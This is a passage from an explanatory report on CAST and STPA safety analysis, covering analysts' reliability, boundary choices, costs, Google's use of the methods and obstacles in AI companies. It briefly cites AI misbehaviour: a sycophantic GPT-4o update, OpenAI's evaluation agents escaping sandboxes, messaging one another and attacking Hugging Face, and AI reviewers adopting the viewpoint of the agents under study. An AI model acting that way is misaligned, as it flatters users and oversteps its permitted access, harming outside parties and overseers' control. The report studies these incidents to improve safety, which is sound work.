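Hulme and colleagues' 2023 reliability study used an AI incident, the Tempe crash. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors analysed it with AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. Before each analysis, they practised the method on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions. To see how far different analysts agreed, the researchers compared the second attempts of ten experienced participants.

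The hit rate is the share of one set of answers that another set matched. The correlation also takes account of the options that both sets rejected, and runs from −1 through 0, which means no relationship, to 1 for perfect agreement. The figures for different analysts are medians, and those for the same analyst are means:

| Comparison | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different analysts: hit rate | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
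| Different analysts: correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Same analyst, four weeks apart: hit rate | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Same analyst, four weeks apart: correlation | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

CAST scored highest when the researchers compared different analysts' findings. They had no obvious reason to favour it, since Hulme and Stanton had helped to create AcciNet. But no method reached the 0.8 hit rate that the researchers considered acceptable.

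Differences between the tasks also explain much of CAST's lead. For CAST, participants placed 17 factors on a control structure with 14 control and feedback links, then labelled each factor as a type of control or feedback failure. For AcciMap, they placed 37 factors on eight levels, then drew the relationships between them. The methods were almost equal on placing factors, with hit rates between analysts of 0.61 for CAST and 0.57 for AcciMap. On the second task, the rates were 0.56 for CAST and 0.27 for AcciMap. Thirty-seven factors can form 666 pairs, so analysts can differ in far more ways when drawing relationships than when choosing a label from a list.

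The labels are still a weak point of CAST. When people labelled the factors a second time, they matched their own earlier answers at an average rate of only 0.43. Stanton's conclusion that the flaws at Tempe were mainly in control, not feedback, depends on this kind of sorting, so it would be doubtful even if his facts had been right. Hulme and colleagues suggest that CAST needs a more user-friendly list of failure types, and note that critics find the current list too engineering-oriented for social systems.

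Practice most likely explains why the ten analysts agreed with each other about the labels more than the 30 participants agreed with their own earlier labels. The comparison between analysts used only the second session, after everyone had trained twice, while the comparison over time also included the first. Only two of the 30 had rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high before the study, so specialists might do better.

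However, the researchers made the task much easier than a real investigation. They supplied the factors and the control structure, and they acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own. Participants also didn't have to find out why an action seemed reasonable to the person who took it, which takes up most of a real CAST analysis. The study therefore measures how consistently people classify findings they are given, and provides little evidence about how consistently they would reach those findings themselves.

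In a 2022 healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, summarised by Hulme and colleagues, three teams drew AcciMaps and found 15, 21 and 31 causal links. The teams were more consistent about the people and events close to the incident than about the organisation above them. This suggests that analysts may agree least about organisational factors, where CAST is supposed to help most.

Leveson's 2011 book has a section on experiments that compare CAST with traditional accident analysis, but comparing methods doesn't show whether two people using CAST would agree. Stanton's expert ratings don't show this either. None of the studies described here tested whether analysts agree on a case involving a government algorithm, a language model or an AI agent.

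### Where analysts part ways

Analysts decide early where the system ends, and that decision affects the rest of the analysis. For example, Enbergs left government policy outside his STPA of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, so his study could not produce a recommendation for parliament.

Two analysts who accept the same boundary can also include different controllers. An analyst who treats the Mountain View crash as an Autopilot failure would naturally include the driver, Tesla and NHTSA. One who treats it as a highway death would add the highway patrol and the state transportation department, and only this analysis leads to the unrepaired crash attenuator.

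Findings also depend on the level of detail. An analyst who draws Uber's driving software as one box can report that it did not brake for Herzberg. An analyst who splits the box into classification, prediction and braking can also identify the discarded tracking history and the delay, each with its own remedy. The level of detail can vary widely. For the 2023 study, the researchers listed 37 factors for AcciMap and 17 for CAST to describe the same crash.

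Analysts can also differ on when to stop asking why. An analyst of the sycophantic GPT-4o update could stop at the reward based on users' ratings and recommend a different reward. An analyst who asks why the tests missed the problem would recommend a test for sycophancy, and one who asks why the testers' unease didn't delay the launch would recommend a rule about who can block a launch. CAST makes a very early stop less likely by requiring an explanation for every controller, but it doesn't specify how many times to ask why about each one.

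Even with those choices settled, analysts can interpret the same evidence differently. OpenAI and METR, for example, disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither used CAST, but CAST has no procedure that would have settled their disagreement.

### When disagreement matters

A defender of CAST can reply that reliability is the wrong standard. In the abstract of the paper that introduced STAMP, Leveson wrote that the best accident models help engineers to "learn as much as possible" about the factors involved. On this view, analysts A and B did not fail by agreeing on only nine factors, because together they gave the company 26 to look into, while A alone would have given it 20.

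Hulme and colleagues answer that pooling unreliable analyses adds false findings along with true ones. Suppose all nine shared factors contributed to the crash, along with five of the 11 that only A listed and three of the six that only B listed. A's list then has 14 true factors and six false ones, and the pooled list has 17 true and nine false. Pooling gives the company three more true factors and three more false ones, without showing which are which.

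For a company trying to learn from its own accident, that trade-off is often worthwhile. Its engineers can check each factor against records and interviews, and overlooking a real hazard usually does more harm than investigating an imaginary one. They might start with the nine shared factors, though two analysts who relied on the same report may both repeat its mistakes. This defence is incomplete, because the same abstract calls for a "less subjective understanding" of accidents, and large differences between analysts count against CAST by that standard.

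The defence is much weaker when someone outside the company has to act on the result. If a regulator could order a recall based on one CAST analysis, the manufacturer could commission another with a narrower boundary. NHTSA and the NTSB have already reached different conclusions about Autopilot, partly because they asked different questions. A regulator that wanted to rely on CAST would have to set the boundary and categories beforehand. Ideally, a second team would also do the analysis independently.

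The stakes are even higher in court, where an analyst's choice of boundary should not decide who goes to prison. Kee, Jun and colleagues report in *A Systemic Analysis of South Korea Sewol Ferry Accident* that by October 2014, 399 people faced criminal charges over the Sewol and 154 of them had gone to prison. Kroll and colleagues note that prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide after the Tempe crash, and describe her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system. CAST can reveal the rest of that system.

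Reliability matters most for statistics across many incidents, because nobody rechecks each case. Suppose a regulator's staff attribute 30 percent of flaws in driver-assistance crashes to feedback one year and 40 percent the next. People in the 2023 study repeated their own labels poorly, so the rise might reflect only a change of staff.

### Mistaking a finished analysis for a safe system

Kroll and colleagues recommend research on applying STAMP to AI but warn that an analysis is valid only within its frame. They argue that the more detailed the frame is, the greater the risk that people will assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

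For example, a diagram of OpenAI's evaluation system drawn before the Hugging Face breach would probably have had no line between agents. More detail about the sandboxes would have made the diagram more convincing without adding one. Two analysts who started from that diagram would probably have agreed with each other.

The warning applies most directly to STPA, which a company can complete before launch and treat as a test it has passed. CAST has no pass mark, but a company can carry out every recommendation and then announce that it has fixed the problem. For example, Uber successfully simulated the Tempe crash with its revised software, but the result was much weaker evidence about the next crash than about that one.

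Kroll and colleagues add that nobody can prove a system absolutely safe, though events can prove it unsafe. Readers would be less likely to mistake a CAST report for a guarantee if it listed what the analyst left out of the analysis and what observation would show that a remedy had failed. For OpenAI's rebuilt package service, one such observation would have been any message from one agent to another.

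## What does a CAST analysis cost, and what keeps AI organisations from using it?

A CAST analysis mainly takes people's time. Someone has to draw the control structure, interview the people involved and check the findings with engineers who have other work to do. Most published figures for this effort are for STPA, so they are only a rough guide. A CAST analyst has fewer scenarios to search than an STPA analyst, but has to find out what many people knew and believed at the time of the incident.

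### Hours, people and interviews

The most precise figure comes from Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Klein, an engineer who works on Google Maps, describes an STPA of a planned system for marking closed roads. He asked the developers for an hour and a half, in which they found three flaws. They then asked for more time. Altogether, five engineers spent about 27 hours and found seven flaws. The 27 hours included fixing the flaws, which only required rewriting the design document because nobody had built the system yet.

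One of the flaws was a mistaken process model, in which the software assumed that the map matched the previous file of road closures. It would compare each new file with the previous one and add only what was new. If it failed to add a closure, it would never try again, because that closure would no longer be new in the next file. Google Maps could then have sent drivers through a parade that the company had known about for months.

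Larger systems take longer to analyse. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) reports "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" for some of the company's most complex systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites an earlier Google pilot that took two engineers five months part-time. If they worked half-time, that is roughly 800 hours, or 30 times the effort on road closures. Google estimated that doing this analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

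Studies that cross organisations also need many interviews. For an STPA of how American laboratories exchange diagnostic data, MIT researchers interviewed 50 people from government, laboratories, health care and industry. A CAST can be smaller. MIT's 2024 CAST of a single harmful event involving laboratory data had five authors and produced dozens of recommendations beyond the changes that followed the first investigation. For a master's thesis, one student applied CAST to the overhaul of an aircraft carrier, where the Navy was worried about suicides and substance abuse among sailors.

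These examples don't establish an average cost for CAST, and neither do the one-hour exercises in the reliability study or Stanton's ratings of ease and time.

Whether CAST is worth the effort for an organisation depends on how it compares with what the organisation already does. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a 2024 trial for the FAA in which about 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA used STPA on real systems. The experts called the safety methods that aviation requires today "heavy and burdensome" and thought STPA could reduce costs. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he had an interest in the result. Many software companies have no such methods to replace, so STPA or CAST would be extra work on top of a short internal review.

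### Google's use of STAMP

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, used to manage risk largely through error budgets. An error budget is how much failure a service may accumulate before its developers have to stop releasing changes. This works for slow pages and brief outages, but not for privacy breaches or lost data, where the acceptable amount is zero. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give this limitation as a reason for turning to STAMP.

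It is harder to tell how far the change has gone. Falzone and Treynor Sloss wrote in December 2024 that the reliability team had adopted STAMP. Google's website more cautiously describes the company as "exploring" the model and using CAST to improve its postmortems, the reports engineers write after an outage. According to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026), one Google engineer has applied STPA and CAST to dozens of critical internal systems over five years. The slides for *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) show that two Google staff also taught with MIT in March 2026, using software outages as the exercise. These examples show sustained use by a committed group, but they don't establish routine use across the company.

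Google has also published a CAST analysis of one of its own incidents. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) examines an import of US Census data that gave cities in six states the wrong names on Google Maps. Users noticed before Google did, and some asked on Reddit why the word "balance" had appeared next to place names. An automated rollback then conflicted with corrections that staff were making by hand.

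Google had already done a root cause analysis. It found that the tools for evaluating the data were inadequate and that the evaluators had checked a poor sample of states. Barroso's CAST went on to ask what each group had believed:

| Group | What it did | What it believed | What made this seem reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program management | Set weak rules for importing data | The data was uniform across states | It had never imported city data from the Census before |
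| Program management | Imported the faulty data | The evaluation had found no problem | It did not know that the tool's default checks did not suit this data |
| Evaluation | Passed on updates with wrong names | The updates were sound | No check looked for misnamed cities |
| Engineering | Delayed the repair | A rollback might be slow, and manual fixes would be quick | Teams had changed, and responsibility was spread among them |

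The most useful finding was that Google's earlier root cause analyses had given program management only cursory feedback when a project had not met its import policies. The way Google learned from incidents therefore partly explained this incident. The CAST analysis also led to improvements in incident response, while the first plan had covered only the tools and the evaluation.

Barroso concluded that CAST taught far more than root cause analysis. This is one engineer's judgement, presented at a workshop for people who use STAMP, and he doesn't say how many hours either analysis took. The incident involved no trained model. Google's other accounts mostly concern maps, cloud services and networks. They show that CAST can work on software at a company that also develops AI, but not whether the teams that train Google's models use CAST.

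### Learning the method

Google's attempts to train its own staff are the best evidence on skills. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company held a first STPA class for 40 people in 2021. Instructors used the Mars Polar Lander and similar cases, and engineers replied that these were interesting but did not seem to apply to pure software. The instructors then tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. The seven participants each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. Participants also found it hard to choose the right level of detail.

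Google next built a three-day workshop around one of its own systems. Registration filled within days, but only about half of those who signed up came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials and is preparing short videos with homework so that engineers can begin an analysis as they learn.

The main obstacles were therefore a lack of time and of experienced people to work with, rather than a lack of enthusiasm. Thomas and Van Houdt similarly conclude that a team should include an expert facilitator, who typically has years of experience leading large projects, and that reading papers or attending conferences is not enough. A CAST team needs the same skill with control structures, and must also be able to interview people about their mistakes without making them defensive. A small AI company is unlikely to employ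 anyone who can do both.

### Deadlines and unwelcome findings

Time for a CAST analysis is scarce because managers reward new features and see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects. Kroll and colleagues list "permanent and relentless rush work" among conditions that preceded past disasters and are common in information technology. They cite Boeing as an example of the consequences. Under business pressure, the company suppressed many safety activities on the 737 MAX. It argued to regulators that MCAS had already performed well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Kroll and colleagues base their argument on past disasters and did not measure how often deadlines stop AI companies from investigating incidents.

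If a CAST analysis takes months, the company may have replaced the model before the analysts finish, and managers can reasonably doubt that findings about the old version still matter. Findings about the model itself may be out of date, but findings about who could stop a release, or why nobody acted on an alert, apply to the next model unless the company has changed those arrangements too.

CAST can also produce findings about managers and regulators, who may decide whether the analysis happens at all. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with a culture of "no bad news", where such findings are unwelcome. There is little direct evidence of an AI company refusing a CAST for this reason. The limits on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach are suggestive, since its agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate, which a CAST would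 ask managers about.

Analysts elsewhere have managed to examine people in authority. Barroso criticised program management at his own company. In a published CAST analysis listed by MIT, researchers found unsafe decisions by the FAA in its oversight of the Sikorsky S-92A, a helicopter that lands on offshore platforms under exemptions from the usual rules. They used an invented accident closely based on a real incident, which let them examine the regulator before anyone had died. However, an invented accident can't show what particular officials believed at the time.

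### Regulators and lawyers

Thomas and Van Houdt's participants, many of them regulators, reported a "strong reluctance" in the aviation industry to bring new methods to authorities that have not adopted them. A company that uses a stronger method may discover a weakness that the required method would have missed. Telling the regulator may then lead to a longer certification and questions that its competitors avoid, so the company has good reason to use the method privately or not at all.

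The same incentive could apply to a CAST analysis of an AI incident. The content would be more sensitive, because a CAST report records who received warnings and why they did not act. The method does not assign blame, but a lawyer could use those facts to do so. This is an inference, since the FAA evaluation concerns certification, not court cases. The Cruise investigation involved a law firm and a heavily redacted engineering report, which is at least consistent with this inference.

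Regulators can provide part of the remedy. The participants proposed pilot programmes in which a company would openly use STPA and discuss the results with the authorities. They also admitted that the FAA lacked guidance for reviewing such work and had too few staff with experience of it. An AI regulator that wanted to see CAST reports would need staff who could judge them. It would also have to avoid assuming that the company that reports the most weaknesses is the most dangerous.

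### Causes that outsiders can't see

If a company won't publish an analysis, outsiders can try to do one from news reports. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tested how much outsiders can learn this way, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Aviation has long had mandatory reporting with analysis of causes, but AI had no equivalent at the time, and the exact causes of incidents were "seldom known by outsiders".

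For each incident, annotators recorded the system's goal, the technology it used and the technical causes of its failure. If the reports did not identify the technology, the annotators looked at similar incidents and asked experts what was likely. They marked each entry as known or potential. Across 41 incidents, 51.32 percent of the entries were potential.

These figures probably overstate how well the causes were understood, because they include the goals, which are nearly always clear from a news report. An average incident had 7.41 entries (1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 causes), of which about 3.6 were known. If all the goals were known, then about 2.4 of the 6.2 technologies and causes were known, or 39 percent.

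The figures are from 2022, cover early work on about an eighth of the database, and concern only technical causes. An outsider can make an informed guess that a translation system lacked training data for some phrase, but has no similar way to guess why a manager released the system. CAST depends on knowing the reasons for such decisions, so even a perfect record of the technology would leave most of the analysis undone. Staff interviews and internal messages would supply more of the missing information, which is why the Robodebt commission, with its legal powers, could explain so much more than the press had.

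### Three ways to reduce the work

Mylius suggests that an STPA could help an AI developer prepare for incidents and respond to them. Investigators could start from the control structure already drawn for the STPA. Holthaus found that drawing the structure was one of the hardest parts to teach, so this could save them a lot of work.

Investigators who reuse an old structure risk trusting a diagram of how the system was supposed to work. In 2021, Google had software that reduced a service's share of computing resources when the service seemed not to need it. The software received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a cut. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene, but nobody was notified, and the cut caused a significant outage. A diagram based on the design could easily have shown engineers supervising these changes. Investigators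 therefore need to check that information travelled along each line, and look for missing lines, such as the one between OpenAI's agents.

A second option is to do less of the analysis. Klein says his colleagues usually complete about 20 percent of an STPA, because by then they have found more than enough to fix. They prioritise fixes by counting the ways each loss could happen and estimating the cost of preventing it. His colleague Snover contrasts this with the MIT approach, which he considers suited to nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem. The seven flaws found in the road-closure system show that a partial analysis can be worthwhile, but not what the other 80 percent would have found.

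A lighter CAST could work in a similar way, preferably by studying fewer controllers while still asking why each one's actions seemed reasonable. That question takes interviews to answer and is the easiest part to drop, but an analysis without it is close to the root cause analysis that CAST was meant to improve on. Barroso's CAST covers only three groups of people and still explains more than the list of faulty tools did.

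The third option is to have a language model write the first draft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for STPA. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then takes every action by every controller and creates an empty slot for each of the four ways it could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so none is skipped by accident. Automatic checks look for vague wording, unverified safety standards and similar faults, and the tool won't produce a report for distribution until an engineer has corrected the errors or written a reason for overriding them.

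Tetteh and colleagues tested the 21 rules that tell the model how to write an analysis, such as not inventing evidence. The rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 adversarial prompts they had not used to write the rules. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. They also had the tool analyse its own design. Two advanced models together arrived at 18 of the 21 rules and all eight further rules for governing the tool. A weaker pair arrived at 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

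An early experiment seemed to show a jump to full coverage of the governance rules, but the jump disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed settings. When they compared analyses by matching labels, those from different models appeared not to match at all, because the models had given the same controllers different names. A better score on adversarial prompts also doesn't show that the tool would find the hazard behind a real accident.

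All of this concerns STPA. For a CAST, a language model could assemble a timeline from thousands of messages, draft the control structure and list interview questions. If it also filled in what people believed, it could invent a convincing reason for a decision, which a reader would find harder to detect than an invented safety standard. METR had a related problem when its AI reviewers adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. An analyst should therefore accept the model's account of what someone believed only if an interview or a document supports it.

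### When a lighter method is enough

Suppose a company has 20 minor incidents a month. If each analysis took 27 hours, which was enough for only part of an STPA, analysing them all would take 540 hours, the full-time work of more than three engineers. An ordinary review is sensible for most of these incidents, provided the harm was small and reversible, the cause is clear and the team can make the repair itself. HFACS or another fixed set of categories can then help the company see which problems recur.

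A full CAST is worth the effort when someone has suffered serious harm, when the same kind of incident recurs after a fix, or when a loss happened even though every part worked as specified. An organisation might also consider one after a near miss that could have been much worse. OpenAI's discovery in late May 2026 that agents had reached the internet would have qualified, although nobody outside the company had yet been affected.

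Outsiders with only press reports should usually choose a lighter method than CAST, however serious the incident is. An AcciMap can show which decisions are linked to the loss in the public record, without implying that the analyst knows what anyone was thinking. The analyst can then publish the questions a CAST analysis would need to answer, so that a court, regulator or journalist with better access can ask them.
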